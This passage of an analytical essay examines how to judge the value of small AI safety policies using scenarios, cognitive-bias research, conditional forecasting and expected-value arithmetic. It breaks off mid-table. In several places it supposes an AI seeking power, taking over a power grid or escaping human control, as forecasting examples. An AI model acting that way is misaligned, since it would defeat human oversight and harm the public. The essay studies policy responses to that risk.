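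Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a future in which America has extra foresight and makes only good choices, while everybody else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to. The optimism would then be limited to America's foresight and choices. China would join the deal because it is losing the race, which requires no unusual goodwill.

The critic doubts that China would see things this way. American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else, and its government may not believe that eight months could be decisive. One author conceded that the argument that China would want a deal becomes significantly weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise how dangerous a gap of a few months could be. He added that the United States would then be more likely to want a deal.

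Séb Krier, a critic who used to work for the British government, argued that scenarios blur description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that their detail can create a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expresses regret at not having done better on this, but describes the problem as an inherent difficulty of the format. A supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", is partly an attempt to clarify the matter. The response still defends scenarios over other ways of recommending AI policy, on the grounds that most policy papers let their authors avoid making any real claims about the future.

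Krier also thinks it is not very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The authors reply that designing a coherent one is very difficult, because ideas they liked often conflicted with another part of the plan and they had to choose. This is a good defence of scenario writing as a way to find contradictions. But a coherent story can still be very unlikely, so coherence doesn't show how much luck the plan needs. The authors could mark each important event as recommended, expected or hoped for, perhaps in footnotes and expandable boxes like those they used for AI 2027.

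Mowshowitz also defends the plan against the complaint that it contains too many unlikely events, replying that a scenario without any "is itself even more unlikely". The 20-step example supports this, since at least one departure occurs 88 per cent of the time. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn also felt at first that too many improbable things had to go right. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is and that the plan was the best available, though a plan can be the best available and still be likely to fail.

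Unlikely things often happen, but that doesn't help much if a plan needs particular ones. Suppose a plan depends on ten favourable events, each with an independent 80 per cent chance. All ten happen only 11 per cent of the time. If the plan can do without any one of them, its chance of success rises to 38 per cent, and if it can do without any two, to 68 per cent. So the number of favourable events in a plan matters less than how many of them it can do without. Mowshowitz similarly says that a good plan shouldn't rely on too many specific good things happening.

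Ryan Greenblatt thinks that verification and very strong transparency would go pretty far, even if governments carried out the rest of the plan in *AI 2040* partially or badly. Readers can test this by removing the scenario's favourable events one at a time. For instance, they could suppose that the Consortium rejects the pause, then consider whether public access to the research would still let somebody notice the danger and persuade a government to act.

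## Why a written scenario seems more likely than it is, and how to correct for it

In this test, the same person invents a future in which the policy matters and then judges how likely that future is. Experiments suggest that inventing the future biases the estimate, because people tend to find a detailed story more likely than they should. In another footnote to its post on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project warns that a writer who has worked out one future "in painstaking detail" may overestimate its chances because it is easier to imagine than the futures nobody has written. The group attributes this to the simulation heuristic, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

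### Judging by ease of imagination

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people often judge probability by imagining how events might unfold. If the imagined events lead easily to an outcome, that outcome seems likely. For example, someone might predict whether two people they know well will get on by imagining them together.

These mental stories leave out much of what could happen. In one experiment, students read about Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager drives a truck into his car at a junction. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work unusually early. About 60 students read each version and completed the family's sentence "If only...". When the route was unusual, 33 imagined a different route and 2 a different time. When the time was unusual, 16 imagined a different time and 8 a different route.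 Nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier.

The students mostly undid the accident by restoring something normal rather than adding something strange. They also tended to change the actions of the person they were thinking about. Among those who took the perspective of the teenager's relatives, 68 per cent removed him from the scene, compared with 28 per cent of those who took the perspective of Jones's relatives.

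An analyst looking for a pivotal scenario will probably do the same. A supporter of the audit rule is thinking about auditors and managers, so the scenario will likely have one of them make a wiser decision. A late shipment of chips might prevent the same disaster, but few people would think to write that.

Kahneman and Tversky also observed informally that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. A chain of twelve believable steps can therefore feel about as likely as a chain of four, even though every extra step is another chance to fail. They expected people to overestimate the likelihood of futures with dramatic turning points and to underestimate that of slow change. AI 2027 has a leaked memo, subpoenas and a 6–4 vote. A future in which companies gradually let AI systems make more of their decisions may seem less likely because it has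 no such scenes. Kahneman and Tversky presented these ideas as hypotheses and said that research was lacking.

### A story rated above one of its parts

In 1983 they published experiments that filled some of this gap. The experiments relied on the rule that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, 142 students read a description of a woman called Linda that made her sound like a feminist and not much like a bank teller. When asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller".

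Another experiment comes closer to scenario writing. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The table gives the average answers (geometric means, which limit the influence of very high estimates) for these questions and two similar pairs. Undergraduates answered the pair about a flood.

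| Outcome | Detail added for the other group | Outcome alone | With the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | A Californian earthquake causes it | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Giving a character a motive had a similar effect. Students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. On average, they ranked "He killed one of his employees" as less likely than "He killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", even though the first statement covers killings for any motive. Scenario writers have to give every actor a reason for what it does. These reasons make a scenario easier to check, but they also make it more convincing than a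 bare statement of the same events.

Reading about the invasion of Poland may have given forecasters a plausible cause that the other group might not have considered, and anyone who thought of it could reasonably have raised their estimate of a break in relations. The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but they don't show whether the detailed story was given too much probability or the bare outcome too little. Relations weren't broken off in 1983, but one year's outcome isn't enough to distinguish a 0.14 per cent chance from a 0.47 per cent one.

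Knowing the subject didn't protect people in a medical version of the test. On average, 91 per cent of physicians rated an unlikely symptom as less probable than the same symptom together with a typical one. Statistical training helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the same kind of error on one version of the Linda question, compared with 82 per cent of undergraduates.

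### Later replications

The Linda result has held up, but not every similar result has. Chandrashekar, Cheng, Fong and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, committing to their design and analysis in advance. They tested 1,032 people on personality descriptions of Linda and a man called James. The fallacy appeared for Linda but not for James, and they found no support for the theory that people simply misread the word "and". FORRT's public atlas of replications therefore records the outcome for *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* as mixed.

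Paying people for correct answers slightly reduces the conjunction fallacy. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants in total. Most of the studies found no significant effect, but together they showed an improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

An analyst can't turn these results into a fixed discount, such as dividing the probability of every written scenario by three. The size of the effect depends on the story, and the replication tested descriptions of people, not political forecasts.

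### Futures nobody has written down

People can also give too little weight to an outcome because it has no single good story. Kahneman and Tversky expected a bias against events that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, if a plan could fail for 50 independent reasons, each with a probability of 2 per cent, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing for at least one of them, even though each reason looks too unlikely to write a scenario about.

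Supporters of a small policy may overrate the scenario they have written in which it changes the outcome, but overlook dozens of other such scenarios. So correcting for both errors won't always lower the policy's estimated chance of mattering.

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found both errors among professional observers of world politics. Experts who strongly believed in a general theory and liked definite explanations were more likely to deny that history could easily have gone differently. For example, someone convinced that nuclear weapons prevent war between great powers might see the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis as almost certain. But when the researchers had experts consider alternative courses of the crisis in detail, the experts judged those alternatives more probable. The more effort they put into this, the greater the risk that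 they would assign "too much subjective probability to too many scenarios".

Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking the question from both directions and reconciling the answers. An analyst could estimate the chance that OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and, separately, the chance that it stops. If the answers are 70 and 50 per cent, at least one has to change. With more than two futures, the list should include "something else", and the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. This prevents the analyst from making one story more probable without making another less probable, though it doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

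### Getting a less biased estimate

The simplest remedy is to have someone else judge the probability. The AI Futures Project recommends outside reviewers partly because writers can become more confident while they are still confused about parts of the story. But reviewers who read the whole scenario first may also find it too convincing. At a 1982 conference in Istanbul, forecasters gave a higher probability to a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations when the description also included a Russian invasion of Poland.

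It is therefore better to give forecasters the steps without the story. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs an AI model to split a forecasting question into up to five smaller ones, for colleagues who don't know the main question. Each smaller question has to be clear by itself, cover something the others don't, and have an answer that isn't almost certain. For the whistleblower law, one question might be whether a federal agency will be able to stop companies from using a model internally by September 2027. A forecaster who hasn't heard about the law has no reason to want the answer to be yes. Later questions depend on earlier ones, so they have to include what has already happened, but a plain sentence such as "Suppose an agency has this power" is enough.

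An analyst who works alone can estimate the probability of each step before writing the story. If the estimated chance that a worried official heads the agency rises from 40 to 60 per cent by the last draft, the analyst has to explain the increase. Writing may have revealed a cause that the analyst had missed, which could justify the higher figure. If the draft has only added details about the official, such as a name and a personality, the estimate should go back to 40 per cent.

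Opponents can use the same list of steps. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends putting one's own probabilities into another person's breakdown of a question, because correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one. If a critic and a supporter agree about everything except whether employees would speak up, the two can spend their time on that question.

The supporter should also write a scenario in which Congress adopts the policy and it fails. For the audit rule, OpenBrain's lawyers might dispute the auditor's report for three weeks, and the committee might vote before it arrives. This scenario needs as much detail as the favourable one, since a single paragraph would look unlikely next to ten pages. Tetlock and Lebow's results suggest that writing the second scenario may make both seem too likely, so the supporter still has to make the probabilities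 add up to 100 per cent.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of the outcome twice, once assuming that a certain event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for finding events worth asking about. In *Conditional Trees*, its researchers McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in many fields. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that would greatly change their estimate and that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening, given any earlier events on the same branch of the tree.

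The researchers turned these events into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One was whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has been seeking power. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their final forecast. The researchers combined these two estimates into each question's value of information, the amount the answer should move the forecast on average.

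As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10 per cent and considers two events.

| | A regulator blocks a dangerous model | An AI takes over a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of losing control if it happens | 7% | 60% |
| Chance of losing control if it doesn't | 12% | 9.5% |
| Average movement of the forecast | 2.4 points | 1 point |

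The question about the regulator is more informative than the one about the power grid because news of the grid, though far more alarming, will probably never come. The most informative question possible would be one whose answer revealed whether people lose control. That answer would move the forecast by 90 points with a probability of 10 per cent and by 10 points otherwise, or 18 points on average. The question about the regulator has 13 per cent of that value, and the one about the grid has 6 per cent.

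McCaslin and colleagues also express their results as a percentage of the maximum. Their best question, about whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.34 per cent. The best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting platforms scored 0.28 per cent. The team compared 13 questions from the interviews with these ten, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

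The interviews can therefore help an analyst find branch points, but the value of information is the wrong score for a marginal policy. That score falls when an event is unlikely, whereas the test assumes that somebody adopts the policy. One of the popular questions, about restrictions on computing power, scored only 0.13 per cent. The forecasters may have thought that restrictions would do little, or that governments were unlikely to impose them, and only the first counts against the policy. The analyst should instead compare the two conditional forecasts, which differ by five points for the regulator in the invented example.

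The study was small, and the superforecasters had very little time to judge low probabilities many decades ahead. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior opinion. It also took more than 20 interviews, which few people would organise to test one small law. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting platform Metaculus, lets anyone answer four of the most informative questions and forecast the final outcome under each answer.

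### Forecasts with and without a policy

Metaculus had already tried conditional forecasts on policies in 2023, in a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The roughly 20 participants were professional forecasters and experts on AI technology and policy. One question was how policies on computer hardware would affect the number of companies and governments at the forefront of AI in 2030. The participants put the chance of there being more than ten at 51 per cent in one forecast and 68 per cent in the other.

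This is a large difference, but an average of only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus said that its forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". If one of five people changes an answer, the median can easily move by several points. The number of developers is also an intermediate effect, and the analyst still has to explain how it would change the outcome.

One of the workshop's groups also wrote a scenario in which terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the scandal leads to an international pause in AI development. The scenario correctly places OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in 2025, but it wrongly keeps China at least five years behind and unable to match even GPT-4. Readers are likely to remember the blackmail plot, but the pause depends largely on China's weakness. A forecaster who considered that assumption on its own might have doubted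 it more.

### When a conditional forecast misleads

A forecast that assumes a law has passed may reflect the conditions that made the law likely to pass rather than its effect. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious AI accident, which would make Congress much more likely to require audits and would also show that AI is more dangerous than people had thought. Suppose too that audits lower the chance of losing control of AI by a fifth, whether or not there has been an accident.

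| | Chance that Congress requires audits | Chance of losing control without audits | With audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| No serious accident | 20% | 10% | 8% |

The law lowers the risk of losing control by three points, from 15 per cent if Congress never required audits to 12 per cent if it required them in every case. But the law seems to raise the risk to a forecaster who knows only whether it passed. If it passed, there is an 80 per cent chance that there was an accident. The risk is 16 per cent with an accident and 8 per cent without one, so the forecaster's estimate is 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 8%, or 14.4 per cent. If the law did not pass, there was probably no accident, and the estimate is 12 per cent, which is 2.4 points lower.

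The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. A government that passes an audit law may be unusually careful about AI in general, and the law's predicted effect will then include the effects of everything else that government does.

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that people can imagine the consequences of a civil war in Saudi Arabia in two ways. They can change only what is needed to include the war, or they can first change whatever would have made it likely, such as years of unrest. The second approach is right for predicting what will happen if there is news of a war. Estimating a law's effect requires something closer to the first, in which the forecasts with and without the law start from the same world before the vote.

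It can help to ask forecasters to assume that the vote in Congress is tied, then estimate the risk if one undecided senator votes for the law and if the same senator votes against it. The two worlds then have the same history up to the vote, including any accident. The answers apply only to worlds where the vote is close, so the analyst should ask separately about worlds with and without an accident.

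### How far to trust the forecasters

If Congress passes the audit law, nobody will find out what would have happened without it, so one of the two forecasts can never be checked against a result. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests reciprocal scoring for such questions, including which measures would reduce a risk. Top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements, so the organisers can reward them without waiting for the outcome. This gives them a reason to think carefully, but it can also reward them for sharing the group's mistakes.

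Randomised experiments offer a more direct check, because chance decides who receives the treatment. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had AI models predict the results of economic studies, nearly all randomised, from plans registered in advance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast based on the average result of the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict.

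Forecasts of a policy's effect can therefore be accurate, at least for the kinds of treatment that economists study. Researchers can test a training course by giving it to some people and not to others, but they can't run that kind of experiment on a national audit law. An AI model's estimate of such a law's effect would be a useful second opinion, but there is much less evidence that such estimates are accurate.

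In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. Such an error also affects estimates of what a policy would do. In the earlier example with three default futures, the audit rule did nothing in a fast race and lowered the risk by two points in a slower one. A panel that underestimates progress will give the slower future too much weight and so overrate the rule. An analyst can check for this by asking the panel to estimate the rule's effect in each default future separately, then recalculating the total with more weight on the fast race.

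## Turning scenarios into an estimate of the policy's value

Once the analyst has listed the relevant futures, estimated how likely each one is and judged what the policy does in it, the rest is arithmetic. The policy's value is the sum, over all futures, of each future's probability times the difference the policy makes there, minus the policy's cost:

*V* = Σ *pᵢ* × (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) − *c*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of future *i*, *aᵢ* is the chance of a good outcome in that future with the policy, *bᵢ* is the chance without it, and *c* is the cost. Each "future" is a group of similar scenarios, such as all those in which a regulator can hold back a model, so some can end well and others badly. The groups must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

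### A compulsory audit

Take a law that makes every AI company undergo an outside audit, with these invented numbers:

| Group of futures | Probability | Good outcome without the law | With the law | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audit changes nothing | 95% | Any | The same | 0 |
| Officials are undecided and can act on a bad report | 4% | 40% | 70% | +1.2 points |
| The auditor wrongly clears a dangerous model | 1% | 60% | 40% | −0.2 points |

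The law raises the overall chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. The analyst can calculate this without knowing how dangerous the first group of futures is, because the share of them in which people keep control, whether 10 or 90 per cent, is the same with and without the law and so cancels out. Two people who disagree about the overall danger can therefore agree about the law's effect, provided they agree about the other 5 per cent.

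The law helps in only 4 per cent of futures but costs money in nearly all of them, because auditors charge fees whether or not anybody acts on their reports. To subtract the cost, the analyst has to express it in the same unit as the benefit. If a government would pay up to $20 billion to raise the chance of a good outcome by one point, a cost of $4 billion is equivalent to 0.2 points, and subtracting it reduces the law's value to 0.8 points.

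### Which guess matters most

The analyst can change one guess at a time, over whatever range seems plausible, and see how far the result moves.

| Guess | Original value | Range | Gain before costs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the futures where the audit helps | 4% | 1% to 10% | 0.1 to 2.8 |
| Effect in the futures where it "changes nothing" | 0 points | −1 to +1 | 0.05 to 1.95 |
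| Size of the help | 30 points | 10 to 40 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Probability of the futures where it harms | 1% | 4% to 0.5% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Size of the harm | 20 points | 40 to 10 | 0.8 to 1.1 |

The probability of the helpful futures affects the estimate most, largely because the analyst knows so little about it that the range is tenfold. The second row, the assumption of zero effect in the first group, is easier to overlook because it looks safe. That group makes up 95 per cent of futures, so a small error in the assumption has a large effect on the estimate. If audits kept safety researchers busy with paperwork and lowered the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point in those futures, almost the whole benefit would disappear.

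The law lowers the chance of a good outcome by about 2.5 percentage points if every guess is at its worst, and raises it by about 4.8 points if every guess is at its best. This range leaves open whether to pass the law, but it shows the need to investigate how often officials are both undecided and able to act, and how audits affect a company's own safety work.

### The same effort elsewhere

A law worth having can still be the wrong thing to campaign for, because a campaign only changes the law's chance of passing. Suppose a year of campaigning would raise the chance that Congress passes the audit law from 30 to 40 per cent. The law is worth one point, so the campaign is worth a tenth of that, or 0.1 points.

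The same people could instead campaign for the deal between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project recommends. If the deal would raise the chance of a good outcome by 30 points, and a year's work would make the deal half a point more likely, the campaign is worth 0.15 points. That makes it a better choice than the audit law, even though it will almost certainly fail. But if the work makes the deal only a quarter of a point more likely, the campaign is worth 0.075 points and the audit law is better. Hardly anyone could tell a quarter of a point from half a point, so the choice is close on these numbers. The comparison also assumes that the two campaigns are independent, but an audit law might make a deal easier to reach.

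The analyst can either compare the two campaigns directly or include the value of the better alternative in the cost, but doing both would count that value twice.

### Why a push is worth more when the odds are near even

The audit law adds 30 points in futures where the chance of a good outcome is 40 per cent. It would probably add much less if that chance were 5 per cent. Log-odds are a convenient way to express this. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

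ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Adding 0.2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.22. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point.

| Chance of success before | Gain from adding 0.2 to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 1.0 points |
| 25% | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points |
| 75% | 3.6 points |
| 95% | 0.9 points |

As in the committee vote, a small policy changes the outcome only in futures that would otherwise fall just short. Such futures are much more common when the odds are even than when failure is nearly certain.

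In the audit example, raising the probability from 40 to 70 per cent multiplies the odds by 3.5. The same increase in odds would raise a 5 per cent probability to only about 16 per cent. The helpful futures would then contribute 0.4 points instead of 1.2, and the law's net gain would fall from one point to 0.2.

Other policies provide a separate route to success, such as an emergency shutdown system that rescues 5 per cent of the futures that would otherwise end badly. This system adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success when that chance is 50 per cent, and 4.75 points when it is 5 per cent, because there are more failures to prevent in the second case. The analyst therefore has to determine whether a policy strengthens the existing effort or provides a backup for it.

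In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the danger of AI escaping human control, proposed measuring progress in log-odds. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would still leave it close to zero. He suggested that people aim for "dignity", which he measured in the log-odds of survival. A project gains one unit of dignity by doubling the odds. On this scale, going from 0.001 to 0.002 per cent counts as much as going from 33 to 50 per cent, although the second change adds about 17,000 times as much probability.

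The proposal was partly about motivation. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts his aim of raising the log-odds but calls the talk of dying depressing. When everyone faces the same odds, the same project is best on either scale, because whatever raises the log-odds most also raises the probability most. The scale matters when an analyst adds up effects across futures with different odds, as the formula does. If the analyst added up log-odds, a given gain would count as much in a hopeless future as in an evenly balanced one, so each effect has to be converted into probability first.

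### An early attempt to estimate the value of extra effort

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) imagines a company called Magma that could build transformative AI within a year. Magma has six months to two years to make its AI safe before a competitor is likely to deploy its own. In a forum discussion the same year, two other writers estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe and how much that chance depends on the amount of work people put into reducing the risk.

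| | More pessimistic author | More optimistic author |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 25% (10–50%) | 56% (42–78%) |
| Relative change if effort halves | 3% (0.5–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–2%) |
| The same change in percentage points | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The authors wanted to know what doubling the effort would achieve, but found it easier to imagine losing half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent. They assumed that the two effects would be similar, and summarised their answers as the effect of a twofold change in effort on relative risk. They define relative risk unusually, dividing the change in risk by the original chance of success. If the risk rises from 20 to 25 per cent, they divide the five points by the 80 per cent chance of success and get a 6.25 per cent increase. The pessimist's 3 per cent is therefore 3 per cent of a 25 per cent chance of success, or 0.75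 points. A reader who took it as 3 per cent of the 75 per cent risk would get 2.25 points.

The pessimist reached 25 per cent by adding up four ways to succeed. Unforeseen theoretical insights contributed 10 per cent. Three others contributed 5 per cent each: a basic theory of how goal-directed systems work, improvised methods that prove good enough, and using AI to understand a model's inner workings well enough to redirect its aims. The optimist started from a 10 to 60 per cent chance that AI would do what its developers intend without months of special work. If it didn't, Magma had an even chance of having useful AI assistants, which would give it a 50 to 90 per cent chance of fixing the problem, compared with 10 per cent without them. The midpoints of these ranges give 61 per cent, while the author's own model gave 56 per cent.

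The optimist expected extra effort to matter less, even though the same push should be worth more at 56 per cent than at 25. The two disagreed about how big a push the effort would give. The pessimist thought that a lot of work in the final months could greatly improve how Magma used its AI systems to make stronger ones safe, but that success depended mostly on how hard the problem is. The optimist thought the chance that people could fix the problem was fairly low, and made no upward adjustment for the field's small size, reasoning that it had either far too few people or far too many. Judging by the optimist's other numbers, another reason may be that more work can't help in futures where AI is safe without special work.

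Both sets of estimates are rough but useful for comparison. The ranges show how far the authors thought their views might move after a few months of full-time thinking, and the pessimist's upper figure is 20 times the lower one. By the pessimist's central estimate, an audit law that gains one point would do more good than half of all the people working on AI risk. A law that binds every company might achieve this, whereas the forum estimates cover only one fairly careful company. Still, if a calculation gives a small law a whole point, the inputs are worth checking again.

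### Decisive policies and broadly helpful ones

All of the audit law's value comes from a few futures where it decides the outcome, but other policies may help a little in almost every future. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is generally sceptical of early AI regulation. He makes an exception for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because, according to the written summary of his September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, they "help in almost any future".

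In the formula, a decisive policy's one large term can equal the sum of a broadly helpful policy's many small terms. The audit law adds 30 points in 4 per cent of futures, which contributes 1.2 points to its estimated value. A transparency law that adds 1.25 points in 96 per cent of futures also gains 1.2 points.

The two kinds of policy are similar. If a transparency law raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent in some group of futures, then it is decisive in one of every hundred detailed stories in that group, changing a bad ending to a good one. Nobody can say in advance which stories those are, because they have little in common. In one, a journalist notices an odd figure in a company's report. In another, the duty to publish makes an engineer repeat a test.

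This makes a broadly helpful policy hard to defend with scenarios, because each scenario in which it matters looks like a fluke. The policy is also hard to refute, because an effect of 1.25 points is far too small to observe, and the true effect might be −1.25. A supporter of a decisive policy can describe the conditions under which it works, but then has to defend an estimate of how likely those conditions are.

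Ball's claim also depends on what "help" means, because transparency may produce useful information in almost any future without changing the outcome in most of them, and the formula counts only changes in the outcome. His argument about avoiding harm is stronger. He fears that early rules could lock society into solving the wrong problem, for example by guarding against rogue AI when the real danger is a company worth $50 trillion. Widely available open models might prevent such a concentration of power, so restricting them could do harm, though he admits that open models might turn out to be terrible. For policies like these, the formula has large terms that nobody knows are positive or negative. A transparency law may have small terms, but few of them are likely to be very negative.

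*AI Preparedness*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, turns a similar preference into a procedure. It starts with more than forty policies for Europe, rates them on urgency, political and practical difficulty, and performance in five AI futures, and keeps the twenty that do well across all five. It marks a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious risks in particular futures. The procedure reduces the risk of relying on one future, but it would probably reject the audit law, which does nothing in 95 per cent of futures, even if the law were worth more than some of the twenty.

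MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, takes nearly the opposite view. According to its 2024 communications strategy, it wants to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and believes that nothing less will prevent disaster. For someone who accepts this, the only important term in the formula is how much a small policy raises the chance of a shutdown. A transparency law that improves every company's safety work but leaves that chance unchanged is worth almost nothing.

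Relying on a few favourable futures is like "playing to your outs" in the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a draw that would let a losing player win. A losing player with 40 cards left, two of which would win the game, should plan on drawing one of those two, because playing safely only delays defeat. The reply to Yudkowsky recommends this attitude to AI risk, but warns against betting everything on one clever scheme. Several readers objected that people working on AI can't count their outs as a card player can. One pointed out that the situation may turn out less bad than it looks, in which case it would have been better to improve the general position. The author replied that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found an out and played to it.

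The formula shows that the two sides disagree about whether the futures an analyst can name contain most of the cases in which any policy could matter. If they do, it makes sense to design a policy for those futures. If most of the cases lie in futures nobody has described, a general improvement, such as more expertise in government, is more likely to be useful when one of them arrives. The AI Futures Project leans towards the second view when it advises people to propose policies that would also work in many plausible worlds other than the one they wrote about. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* also leans this way. It names four kinds of work that can each improve the odds: research on giving AI the intended aims, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. It describes this as about as much of a plan as anyone needs for now.

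Better design can also make a policy decisive in more scenarios. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises company plans that fail if any one of several conditions is false, and recommends plans that can succeed in more than one way. Suppose a regulator, an insurer and a company's board each have an independent 20 per cent chance of acting on a bad audit report. If the law works only when all three act, it works 0.8 per cent of the time. If any one of them is enough, it works 49 per cent of the time. Sending the report to all three might therefore make the law more effective than tougher fines would.

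### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can seem to justify anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving all eight billion people alive today is worth eight lives on average. If the population stays at its present size for a million years, about 100 trillion more people will be born, and the same chance seems worth 100,000 lives. A lobbyist could use this reasoning to demand almost any sacrifice for a law with almost no chance of mattering.

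One reply is that the probabilities in AI policy aren't tiny. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes the dangers as "plausible enough to dominate most common sense ways to perform cost-benefit analysis". But this reply addresses only the chance of a disaster, and the formula depends on the chance that a particular law prevents it. The first may be 20 per cent while the second is one in a billion. The objection doesn't apply to the audit law because its supporters put the second chance at a whole percentage point, but they have to show that this is right.

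A small probability can be a sound reason for a policy if it has been measured. A seat belt saves a life on only a tiny share of journeys, but records of millions of accidents show how often. When nobody has measured the probability, it is just as easy to invent a harmful effect of the same size. A supporter who claims a one-in-a-million chance that a law saves humanity should explain why there isn't a two-in-a-million chance that it does the opposite. A commenter on the reply to Yudkowsky argued that the harmful chance is often larger, because it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem.

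The size of the stakes also matters less than the objection implies. If one AI law gains 1 point towards an outcome and another gains 0.5 points towards the same outcome, the first is twice as good whether that outcome affects a thousand lives or all future generations. Enormous stakes matter only when someone compares AI policy with something else, such as hospitals.

If an analyst ignores any probability below a fixed limit, such as one in a million, the estimate depends on how they divide the futures. A policy that matters in a future with a one-in-500,000 chance would count. But if the analyst split that future into three equally likely versions, each would have a one-in-1.5-million chance, and the policy would appear worthless. The analyst would also give no value to ten thousand policies that each had a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a different disaster, although together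 they would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing at least one.

A better remedy is to give an estimate less weight when it is less reliable. Suppose most small AI laws gain about 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the analyst estimates that the audit law would gain 1 point, with a standard error of 1. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, combining them gives about 0.13 points. An estimate of 10 points with a standard error of 10 gives only 0.10, so a larger estimate with a proportionally larger error raises the result less. Reducing the error on the original estimate to 0.2 would raise the combined figure to 0.55. This calculation assumes that very effective small laws are extremely rare, which supporters of a particular law may dispute.

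Yudkowsky himself rejects the argument that people should bet on an unlikely scheme because everyone is doomed if it fails. He thinks this argument could justify at most one improbable assumption, but that people who reason this way keep adding more. If five independent assumptions each have a 10 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 100,000. Someone who made them one at a time over several months may not have noticed how small the combined chance had become.

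## Policies that work only together or prepare the way for others

The value formula compares a world with one new policy to a world without it. If two policies work only together, the formula gives each a value of zero. An analyst who tests a list of policies one at a time can therefore reject them all, even if together they would have prevented a disaster. The same method can also make dangerous behaviour look harmless.

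### Three developers and one disaster

Suppose three companies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence. The first to succeed decides everyone's future, because its system can stop any later one. Each company has a 10 per cent chance of giving its system safe aims. The chance of catastrophe is then 90 per cent of the chance that at least one company succeeds.

| Companies | Chance that anyone succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last company |
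|---|---|---|---|
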